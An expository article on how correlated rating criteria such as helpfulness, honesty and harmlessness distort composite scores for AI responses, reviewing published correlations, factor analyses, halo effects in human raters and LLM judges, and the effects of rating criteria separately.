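In both rows, helpfulness covers accuracy and instructions. In the second row, the developer credits accuracy when imagining a fully helpful response and again when imagining a fully honest one, because both times they start from a response with everything at its worst. Accuracy therefore gets 80 points instead of 40. This error comes entirely from the definitions and doesn't depend on the developer having observed a correlation.

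This defence of uncorrected sums works only if the weights are trade-offs, and many weights are set more loosely. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common procedure in which experts distribute 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to the ones they consider important. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights based on the names of criteria and how important they seem, because a criterion such as safety may get a very high weight even when the options hardly differ on it. A developer who gives helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness a third each has probably done something similar, treating three separate concerns as equally important without considering that two of them might nearly always rise together. On learning that the effective weights are 38%, 38% and 24%, this developer could fairly say that the composite isn't what they intended, even if the criteria's definitions don't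 overlap.

I find this reply convincing as a reason to check the weights, but not as a reason to correct them automatically.

Correcting for correlations also means guessing that the developer wanted the criteria to have equal influence over the ranking. Equal influence may not be achievable. For most of the six indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the stated importance. Some weights also allow for the overlap already. NVIDIA's researchers fitted the HelpSteer2 weights to a benchmark, so a later correction for correlation would undo part of that fit.

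Asking the developer which response is better in pairs such as F and G gives more direct evidence. If they prefer G, equal weights of 1 don't reflect their values, whatever caused the correlation of 0.8. If they prefer F after seeing the reckless suggestion, the uncorrected sum ranks this pair as they want.

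## How much do existing ratings overlap?

The running example assumes that helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.8. Published correlations between criteria range from about zero to well above 0.9, partly because researchers collected and analysed the scores in different ways.

### Correctness and helpfulness in human ratings

For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected human ratings of 37,120 responses on the same five criteria that HelpSteer2 used a year later. One model wrote all the responses, and one person rated each. The table gives the correlations between helpfulness and the other criteria from the two correlation matrices.

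| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness with helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence with helpfulness | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity with helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity with helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Standard deviation of coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 |

In HelpSteer, the other four criteria together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (a correlation of 0.8525). Coherence alone accounts for 40%, but nearly all of that overlaps with correctness, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only 0.3 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%, so adding the helpfulness and correctness scores comes close to counting one criterion twice.

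These figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Wang and colleagues think the correlations changed because the models had improved. They argue that once nearly every response is coherent, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy.

### Spread and noise

That may be right, but a correlation also depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose the spread of one score changes by a factor u, while the trend line and the scatter around it stay the same. A correlation of r then becomes

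ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The standard deviation of helpfulness grew by a factor of 1.30 between the datasets, probably because HelpSteer2's responses came from many models, with 8 to 340 billion parameters, and from some people. This change alone would raise the correlation of 0.85 to 0.90. The standard deviation of coherence fell to 0.84 times its earlier value, which would lower the correlation of 0.63 to 0.57. This fall is a ceiling effect. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, and when almost every response gets full marks on a criterion, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with other ratings.

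Random rating errors also lower correlations. The standard correction uses each score's reliability, the share of its variance that isn't random error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

HelpSteer2's raters agreed much less about coherence (0.43) than about helpfulness or correctness (both 0.79). If we treat these agreement figures as reliabilities, which is only roughly right, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.69 for coherence and 0.92 for the other two. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.50 between coherence and helpfulness for unreliability then gives 0.50 / √(0.69 × 0.92), or 0.62.

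For correctness and helpfulness, the same correction gives a correlation of 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula assumes that a rater's errors on the two scores are unrelated, but here they may be related. A halo effect could link them. The guidelines could too, because they include correctness in helpfulness, so a rater who misses a factual error will score both too high even without a halo effect. The excess over 1 is also small enough that imprecise reliability estimates could explain it.

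### UltraFeedback and harmlessness

Published correlations among UltraFeedback's four aspects are hard to find, but anyone can compute them from the scores that Cui and colleagues released. The guidelines mention factual error under three aspects, which should raise the correlations. The choice of models should raise them too, because the models ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 and differed greatly in general quality. However, Cui and colleagues also gave the models varying instructions, each written to encourage one of the four aspects, which should weaken the correlations by making the responses differ in more than general quality.

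Helpfulness and harmlessness may correlate negatively. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes them as "partially anti-correlated objectives". It reports that reward models trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness did significantly worse than chance on comparisons of harmlessness, and vice versa. This means each model tended to prefer the response that people had rejected. For example, a model that has learned to favour compliance will often favour the answer that explains how to do something dangerous.

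This suggests the coefficient is negative but doesn't give a value that a developer could put into the formula for effective weight. The harmlessness comparisons also came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies, so the conflict may be weaker on ordinary questions.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found a more mixed pattern. Reward models trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, but models trained on harmlessness did better on tests built around responses that look helpful but are imprecise, including tests of factuality and exact instruction-following. Models trained on both objectives often fell well short of the specialized ones. The correlation could therefore be negative for dangerous requests and positive where both criteria reward care with facts. The 0.1 in the running example is an assumption,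 so a developer needs to measure the real value on the prompts they plan to use.

### How many dimensions?

Correlation matrices become hard to read as the number of criteria grows, since five criteria form 10 pairs and 16 form 120. Eigenvalues summarize the matrix in as many numbers as there are criteria.

The eigenvalues are variances of weighted sums of the standardized scores, where the squared weights in each sum add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance any such sum can have. The second is the largest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with the sum that gives the first, and so on. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of criteria.

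In the running example, the eigenvalues are 1.82, 0.98 and 0.20. The first corresponds to a sum of mostly helpfulness and honesty, and the second almost entirely to harmlessness. The third corresponds to the difference between helpfulness and honesty, which varies little because the two usually rise together.

The effective number of dimensions summarizes how evenly the variance is distributed. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum, divided by the sum of their squares:

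(1.82 + 0.98 + 0.20)² / (1.82² + 0.98² + 0.20²) = 9 / 4.32 ≈ 2.1.

Three uncorrelated criteria would give a value of 3, and three copies of one criterion would give 1. So the three scores in the running example carry about as much separate information as two uncorrelated scores.

The number of effective dimensions can't replace effective weights, because it is calculated from squared correlations and so doesn't distinguish conflicting criteria from redundant ones. There would be 1.9 effective dimensions whether harmlessness correlated with both other criteria at 0.3 or at −0.3, but the effective weight of harmlessness would be 28% at 0.3 and 12% at −0.3.

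*CounselPlex* (Kim, Godiva and Ro, 2026) includes a full correlation matrix for an LLM judge. GPT-4.1 scored replies in counselling conversations from 1 to 5 on empathy, coherence, use of earlier context, choice of strategy, and awareness of the underlying problem. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, with the highest between empathy and choice of strategy. The five ratings therefore amount to about 1.5 effective dimensions. Awareness of the problem correlated at 0.88 with use of context, but Kim and colleagues still report it separately because it bears on the question their system was built around.

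These correlations come from the reference replies in two datasets. One dataset's replies scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on every criterion, and pooling groups with such a difference creates correlation by itself. Suppose two models' scores average 2 and 4 on both helpfulness and honesty, and that within each model the two criteria are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. In the pooled data, each criterion has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance is 1, so the criteria correlate at 0.5. Pooling easy and hard prompts has the same effect. In the counselling data, the gap between the datasets is probably small compared with the spread of individual scores, so it is unlikely to explain much of a correlation of 0.69 or more.

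### Near-identical criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found even more overlap on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which an LLM judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Four judges compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Each judge then considered how much each criterion should matter for the task and gave an overall verdict. The judges were told not to mix criteria.

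In one set of comparisons, averaged over the four judges, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. A rank correlation compares the order that two scores produce and ignores the distances between them. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.93, the first eigenvalue would be 4.72 out of 5, and there would be 1.1 effective dimensions.

Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, a criterion's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. The sums behind the eigenvalues can serve as rough factors for the running example:

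| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.94 | −0.12 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | −0.12 |
| Harmlessness | 0.23 | 0.97 |

Here each criterion loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the other. On Arena-Hard Auto, most judges' criteria loaded on several factors. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the scores have poor discriminant validity, meaning there is little evidence that criteria with different names measure different things.

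They then tested how well the five scores predicted the judge's own verdict. One model added the scores with the best possible weights, and another also included their squares and products. The more flexible model explained only two to four percentage points more of the variance. The table shows the variance it left unexplained.

| Judge | Variance of the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
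| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

It may seem odd that criteria can be nearly interchangeable and still fail to explain the verdict. But agreement among the criteria is a separate matter from their agreement with something else. Five thermometers on one wall agree almost perfectly and are still a poor guide to whether it will rain. If five criteria all correlate at 0.93 with one another and at c with the verdict, together they explain

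5c² / (1 + 4 × 0.93) ≈ 1.06c²

of its variance. When c is 0.3, one criterion explains 9% and all five explain 9.5%.

It is still unclear why a judge's verdict would differ from its own scores. The instructions let the judge weight the criteria differently for each task, but if an answer gets nearly the same score on every criterion, any positive weights will give nearly the same weighted average, so the weighting can't explain much of the difference.

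The two findings may instead describe different levels, individual judgments and averages for whole models. Feuer and colleagues don't specify which of these their rank correlations compare. Averaging over 500 requests removes most of the random variation, so ratings on different criteria could correlate strongly across models but much more weakly across individual answers. When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgments into one rating per model, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. This fits that explanation, though five predictors can fit a dozen or so models quite closely anyway.

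When a program couldn't find a score in a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This affected 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores, depending on the setup, and may have weakened the relationship between those scores and the verdict. It affected only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores, so missing scores can't explain the 26.2%. All four judges are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may follow their own scores more closely.

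In a further test, the judges scored correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed a great deal, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues infer that scoring all the criteria together didn't cause the failures. If each criterion still ranks the models in the same order, the criteria still overlap at the level of whole models. But the test left out completeness and safety, and they report no correlations from it, so it doesn't show whether the judges distinguished the criteria better on individual answers.

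### Ratings with less overlap

LLM judges' scores on different criteria aren't always highly correlated. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 16 criteria to assess the feedback that AI tutors gave on computer science assignments. Three researchers rated 200 pieces of feedback, and several of their quality scores rose and fell together. A version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 100 of the human-rated examples, rated another 2,000 pieces, and most correlations between its scores were near zero. Qian and colleagues interpret the human pattern as a halo effect and see the judge's separate scores as an advantage, because a friendly tone can't hide a factual error if the judge scores the two independently.

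The people and the judge rated different feedback, which weakens the comparison. The judge's scores for content quality were also close to the ceiling, with the ten tutors averaging between 91 and 99 out of 100. And the judge may have been unreliable on these criteria. Its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.32, compared with an average of 0.49 for the human raters in a calibration round. Near-zero correlations can mean that a judge distinguishes the criteria well or that its scores are mostly noise.

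Qian and colleagues also counted factors using the Kaiser criterion, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. They found four factors in the people's ratings and six in the judge's, which again suggests that the judge separated the criteria more. But the rule is crude. In the running example, it would keep only one factor and drop the one for harmlessness, which is almost unrelated to the other two criteria, because its eigenvalue is 0.98. When Qian and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues in descending order and looked for where the curve levelled off, they found five factors in both sets of ratings.

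Human ratings can also overlap only moderately. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, asked 193 people to try two chatbots each and rate them on factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptiveness, and responsiveness to correction. Participants had to include trick questions, such as asking about the career of an invented chemist. Correlations between the five ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, which amounts to 2.2 effective dimensions.

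Each criterion had two questions, one worded positively and one negatively. Müller and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for the ten questions. Alpha measures how far a set of K scores vary together:

α = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the separate variances / variance of the total).

Alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.6 for the three criteria in the running example and 0.89 for helpfulness and honesty alone. A high alpha is desirable for questions about one criterion, but it is a warning sign of overlap when the criteria should be distinct.

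Having two questions per criterion also makes it possible to calculate the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. This is the average correlation between questions about different criteria, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlations between questions about the same criterion. It adjusts for noise in much the same way as the reliability correction for HelpSteer2. Factual accuracy and source reliability had the highest correlation, at 0.72. The two questions on accuracy correlated at 0.79 and the two on sources at 0.71. If all the questions have equal variance, questions from the two different criteria correlate at 0.63 on average, so

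HTMT = 0.63 / √(0.79 × 0.71) ≈ 0.84.

Researchers often take a heterotrait-monotrait (HTMT) ratio above 0.85 or 0.90 to mean that two criteria aren't distinct. The ratio for this pair is just below these cutoffs, although Müller and colleagues describe their criteria as "non-redundant" based on the uncorrected correlations. For source reliability and responsiveness, the ratio is about 0.51. A developer can't calculate HTMT from one helpfulness score and one honesty score, but could do so by asking two differently worded questions about each.

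The design of the study probably raised all these figures. Müller and colleagues chose trick questions because ordinary use would have put most ratings near the top of the scale, and they acknowledge that the extra variation favours a high alpha. They also pooled ratings of five chatbots and call this choice conservative, but pooling would raise the correlations if some chatbots were better on every criterion, as it did with the two models that averaged 2 and 4. Differences between generous and harsh participants would also raise them.

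### What a general factor can't reveal

When all the criteria correlate positively, a factor analysis often yields a general factor, a single unobserved variable that accounts for much of the correlation among them. This factor may not be halo, even when the first eigenvalue is as large as it seems to be on Arena-Hard Auto.

But the correlations in that experiment have other possible causes. The judges were told that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and that correctness includes following any instructions about style. So the definitions overlap, and length can affect at least two of the scores. The models behind the highest correlations also ranged from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and almost any sensible criterion would rank GPT-4 above the smaller model.

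Each of these causes could produce a large first eigenvalue, and so could a judge that forms one general impression and bases all five scores on it. The eigenvalues and loadings are calculated entirely from the correlations, so they can't show which cause was responsible. To find out, researchers have to change how the judge gives the ratings, or measure a suspected cause such as length and check how much of the correlation remains among responses of the same length.

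## Do raters show a halo, and does separate rating reduce it?

Psychologists have studied halo in people's ratings since 1920, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to LLM judges.

### Halo in people's ratings

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying how US Army officers rated the men under them. The officers judged physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately. In one group of ratings, physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought correlations like these were "too high and too even". A strong build might help a man to lead, but there is little reason for it to correlate almost as strongly with intelligence. He concluded that the officers formed a view of the whole man and let it influence every score.

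His argument depends on a guess about the true correlation between physique and intelligence. If it is zero, halo makes up 31% of each score's variance, but if it is 0.31, there is no halo.

For a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Each student watched one interview and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group thought that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, but the experiment suggests that disliking him made them rate his looks and accent lower.

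This is stronger evidence than a correlation across many instructors, where the warm ones might really be better groomed. Here the students saw the same man in both films, so a true difference in looks can't explain the gap. His mannerisms are a weaker test, since acting coldly probably changed them. A researcher can do the same with an AI response by changing one quality, leaving the others alone, and checking whether the other scores change. The capability of the model that wrote the response can't explain a change, because both versions start from the same text.

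William Cooper reviewed the research on halo in 1981. Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, quotes his description of halo as "putatively inflated correlations". The word "putatively" is needed because the true correlations are usually unknown. Cooper also described a "halo-accuracy paradox", in which ratings with more halo are not reliably less accurate. A 1989 meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer found only a weak relationship between halo and accuracy.

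The paradox makes sense if the qualities are related. Suppose true helpfulness and true honesty correlate at 0.8, and a rater can judge helpfulness accurately but sees only imperfect signs of honesty. An honesty score based on those signs alone correlates at 0.71 with true honesty. Because helpful responses are usually honest too, the rater can raise this to 0.86 by combining the signs with helpfulness in the best proportions. But the score's correlation with helpfulness rises from 0.57 to 0.93, because each standard deviation of helpfulness now adds 0.59 to the honesty score directly. If a developer adds the two scores, helpfulness counts about 1.6 times in the composite. Using helpfulness to judge honesty can therefore make the honesty score more accurate but the composite worse.

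### Residual halo in LLM judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli measured halo in 12 LLM judges using 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and the rest were in English. ENEM essays are scored on five criteria, such as command of formal written Portuguese, each worth up to 200 points in steps of 40. Each judge gave all five scores in one reply and graded every essay three times.

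Sunkavalli calculated residual halo, which is the correlation among a rater's criterion scores that remains after a statistical model has accounted for the quality of the work and the severity of the rater. The model is a many-facet Rasch model. Leaving out a small adjustment for the three repetitions, it is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ.

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives score level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level just below. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the criterion, and τₖ the difficulty of the step up to level k. If the right-hand side equals 1, the judge is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher level as the lower one.

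The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the scores together, which gives each essay one quality, each judge one severity and each criterion one difficulty.
2. Use these numbers to work out the score that the model expects from each judge on each criterion of each essay.
3. Subtract the expected score from the actual one, and divide by the standard deviation that the model predicts. The result is a standardized residual.
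4. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of criteria across the essays. Five criteria form ten pairs, and the average of the ten correlations is the judge's residual halo.

Suppose a model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points for grammar and 120 for argument, with a standard deviation of 40 for each. If the judge gives 160 for both, both standardized residuals are +1. One such essay means little, but if the judge's scores usually differ from the predictions in the same direction on both criteria, the residuals correlate.

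Residual halo can include honest disagreement, because the model assigns each essay a single quality level. A judge who reads an essay carefully and thinks better of it than the rest of the panel will score it higher than the model predicts on all five criteria.

On the ENEM essays, average residual halo was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of that to real differences between the essays.

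### Are the judges worse than people?

Sunkavalli had planned to compare these figures with trained human raters, who had scored two sets of the English essays. In the first comparison, average halo was 0.15 among the humans and 0.116 higher among the judges, just over the margin of 0.10 fixed in advance. But the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the humans and, for each set, fitted one model to all the scores.

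| Comparison | Residual halo, LLM judges | Residual halo, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | 0.15–0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00–0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays and traits, first set | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, second set | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed. On neither set did any judge show more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans.

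The humans' halo figures rose steeply between the two comparisons even though their scores were the same, probably because the estimates of essay quality changed. In the first comparison, the estimates for the human raters came only from their own scores, so they included much of what the two raters agreed on. In the second, 11 judges outnumbered the two humans. When a human liked an essay more than the judges did, the human's scores on every trait exceeded the model's predictions, and the difference counted as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans, as the first may have been to the judges. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and admits that the second check might never have happened if the first had favoured the judges.

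So LLM judges show residual halo, but there is no good evidence that they show more than trained people do. These scores also measure essay traits, not honesty. None of the criteria involve marking down a well-written response for overstating what the writer knows, which is where halo would distort an honesty score most.

### Damaging one quality on purpose

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran an experiment closer to Nisbett and Wilson's. They took 1,000 short texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and used GPT-4 to make 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect of the text. LLM judges then scored the original and edited versions on 11 aspects, one per prompt. Forty human annotators checked, on a sample of the texts, which scores each edit should lower. With the most detailed definitions, their judgments matched the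 researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after four of the edits.

| Edit | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Extra details that the source doesn't support | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
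| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the score for non-contradiction by a third as much as the score for grammar, though they shouldn't make a text contradict its source. They ought to lower fluency, because its definition includes correct grammar. Changing a fact so that the text conflicted with its source had a larger effect on unrelated scores. In one example, a man in a chat about tablets says that other brands are better than Apple, and the edited summary has him say, in a perfectly grammatical sentence, that Apple is the best. Across all the texts with this kind of edit, grammar and fluency scores fell by about three quarters as much as the score for non-contradiction.

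The judge failed differently in the last row. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should have lowered the coherence score, but the score barely changed, so the small changes in the other columns aren't evidence that the judge rated the aspects separately.

GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage than GPT-3.5, but it also lowered scores on unrelated criteria more. Instructions to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The same pattern appeared even when the prompt contained no criterion, which led Hu and colleagues to suspect that the models react to errors in grammar and fact by default. These models are old, so the effect sizes are only of historical interest. The experiment also didn't include helpfulness or honesty.

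Separate prompts were not enough to prevent spillover, which matters for any judge. Each prompt asked about a single aspect, so earlier scores in the same reply can't have caused the spillover.

A developer could run a similar test on the response about the flat car battery by putting the steps in a confusing order while keeping every claim and expression of doubt. This should lower only the helpfulness rating, so any fall in the honesty rating would be halo. The reverse edit, changing "the alternator may be failing" to "the alternator is certainly failing", is harder to interpret. It should lower the honesty rating, but it could also rightly lower the helpfulness rating, since the user might buy an alternator they don't need.

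The developer should also check that the intended score moves, because a judge that misses the change altogether will look free of halo when none of its scores move. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small language model wrote pairs of health answers, with one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. A second small model, acting as judge, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. The researchers checked the pairs, but some may still not have differed as intended.

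### Earlier scores in the same reply

A language model generates each part of its reply from the text before it, so if it scores four criteria in one reply, the first score is part of the input for the second. This could produce a halo even without a general impression.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Part of this gap is a ceiling effect, because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent. The correlation also can't show whether the coherence score influenced the consistency score or both came from the same impression.

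Moving a criterion to a different place in the scoring order is a better test. Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs that two raters rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its τ with the experts was 0.400. When it scored coherence second, third and fourth, τ was 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. Ignoring ties, GPT-3.5 and the experts agreed on 70.0% of pairs when coherence came first and 68.4% when it came fourth. On this evidence, earlier scores seem to have only a small influence.

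Newer LLM judges may also keep criteria apart better than GPT-4 did. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warned that LLM judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. But in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, though the judges grouped the criteria differently. Crowdworkers separated them much less and came close to "scoring a single item four times".

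In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an invented previous score affects a model's grades. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average grade from seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect in the setting where they tried it.

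This is weaker evidence of halo than it may seem. The invented scores stood for an earlier round of grading, not for other criteria. Also, an earlier score creates a correlation only if a high one raises the next score and a low one lowers it. In the few cases Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, the presence of the note mattered far more than the number in it. A judge that lowers every score by the same amount is harsher, but the correlations between its criteria stay the same. Scores above the pass mark might have a different effect.

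The other criteria in a prompt can affect a verdict too. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on one criterion at a time with its verdicts on a whole checklist. The main test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which each response has its own list of yes-or-no criteria. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of responses. Chance explains little of this, since repeating the same prompt gave at least 98% agreement. The changes seem to be scattered widely, since a list of ten criteria would match completely about 30% of the time if they fell at random. But these figures measure the judge's sensitivity to its prompt rather than its halo, because a changed verdict isn't necessarily closer to the others.

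Changing the order of the criteria may reduce halo, but the evidence is thin. Kim had 11 newly trained people mark 30 essays for content, organization, vocabulary and language use, in a standard order, in reverse and at random. The average correlation between criteria was 0.76, 0.79 and 0.74 respectively. A Rasch analysis also favoured the random order. However, the four scores for an essay varied most in the standard order, with a variance of 0.66 against 0.59 in the random order, which points the other way because halo should make the scores more alike. Kim thinks that a random order helps because similar criteria, such as content and organization, no longer always follow each other. A developer could easily try this with an LLM judge.

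### Rating one criterion at a time

Sunkavalli tested separate rating on 125 of the ENEM essays by having six cheaper judges score each of the five criteria in its own call. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory and was added after the main study. It left out the more expensive judges, whose halo may have less room to fall. The three Claude Sonnet models already had residual halo between 0.15 and 0.20 when they scored all the criteria together.

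Halving the correlation reduces the effect on a sum by less than half. By the formula for how halo accumulates, the shared part of five residuals makes up 69% of the variance of their total if they all correlate at 0.31, and 49% if they all correlate at 0.16.

Separate rating also changes people's scores. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) paid crowdworkers to rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on five criteria, either one criterion per task or all five at once. Each worker's scores for the same text varied less across the criteria when they rated all five at once, with a variance of 0.34 instead of 0.54 for the reviews and 0.40 instead of 0.56 for the profiles. The average scores barely changed.

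Ito and Kashima attribute the smaller variance to halo, which is probably part of the explanation. But they published the single-criterion tasks on different days, and a worker who was generous one day and strict the next would give more varied scores across criteria even with the same amount of halo. They acknowledge that separate tasks can't remove halo completely, because a worker may judge even a single criterion by an overall impression of the text.

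Lower halo would be a poor bargain if the scores became less accurate, so accuracy needs its own test. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three LLM judges on nine sets of human-rated texts, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request. Only 4 of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference in accuracy:

| Judge | Texts | More accurate method | Difference |
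|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Learners' essays | Whole rubric | 5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learners' essays | Whole rubric | 6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Long answers to questions | Separate criteria | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | HelpSteer2 responses | Separate criteria | 4.5 points |

The HelpSteer2 result is the most relevant to helpfulness ratings, but it isn't robust. It isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the other two judges did no better with separate criteria on the same data. Human labels are also a problematic test, because if people's general impressions influenced the labels, a judge with a similar halo could match them better than a judge without one. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time on Arena-Hard Auto left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

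### What separate rating costs

Separate rating is less expensive than the number of requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests, but the total cost was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high. Much of the cost is for the text that a judge writes, and the judge has to reason about each criterion and explain its verdict whether the criteria are rated separately or together. The extra cost tends to grow with the number of criteria. Ito and Kashima paid human raters 2 cents for one criterion and 5 cents for all five together, so rating all five separately cost twice as much.

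Training may offer some of the benefit of separate rating with a single call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* trained judges to reason about each item on a checklist as they would if they saw it alone. On a set of scientific questions, the share of responses that Qwen3-32B scored identically whether it saw the items together or separately rose from 25% to 42%. On HealthBench, it stayed at 36%. The method trains the judge to match its own separate verdicts, so it would also copy any halo in them.

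Some developers already collect separate human judgments. For the BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets, researchers at Peking University had annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This spares annotators from having to weigh safety against usefulness. But they still read the whole response for each comparison, so a bad impression can affect both judgments.

### Overlap that remains

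Even completely separate rating would remove only the overlap caused by the raters' own halo effect. If both sets of guidelines mention accuracy, one person rating only helpfulness and another rating only honesty would still both mark down the response with the wrong battery voltage. Both would also still score the stronger model higher.

In the running example, helpfulness and honesty correlate at 0.8 and harmlessness has an effective weight of 24%. The effect of separate rating depends on how much of that correlation comes from halo and on which scores the halo affects. In the second and third rows below, halo affects only helpfulness and honesty and makes up half the variance of each, so their true correlation is 0.6. In the last row, a general impression affects all three scores and makes up a tenth of the variance of each. The scores are standardized again after each change.

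| Ratings | Correlation of helpfulness and honesty | Correlation of each with harmlessness | Effective weight of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.80 | 0.10 | 24% |
| Halo in two scores, its share of the variance halved | 0.70 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Halo in two scores, removed completely | 0.60 | 0.14 | 27% |
| Halo in all three scores, removed completely | 0.78 | 0.00 | 22% |

In the second row, separate rating works about as well as it did in Sunkavalli's test, and harmlessness gains about one percentage point of influence. Even removing the halo completely would leave its share well short of a third. In the last row, harmlessness loses influence because only the general impression made it rise and fall with the other two scores. The ratings would be more accurate, but the composite would be even less balanced.

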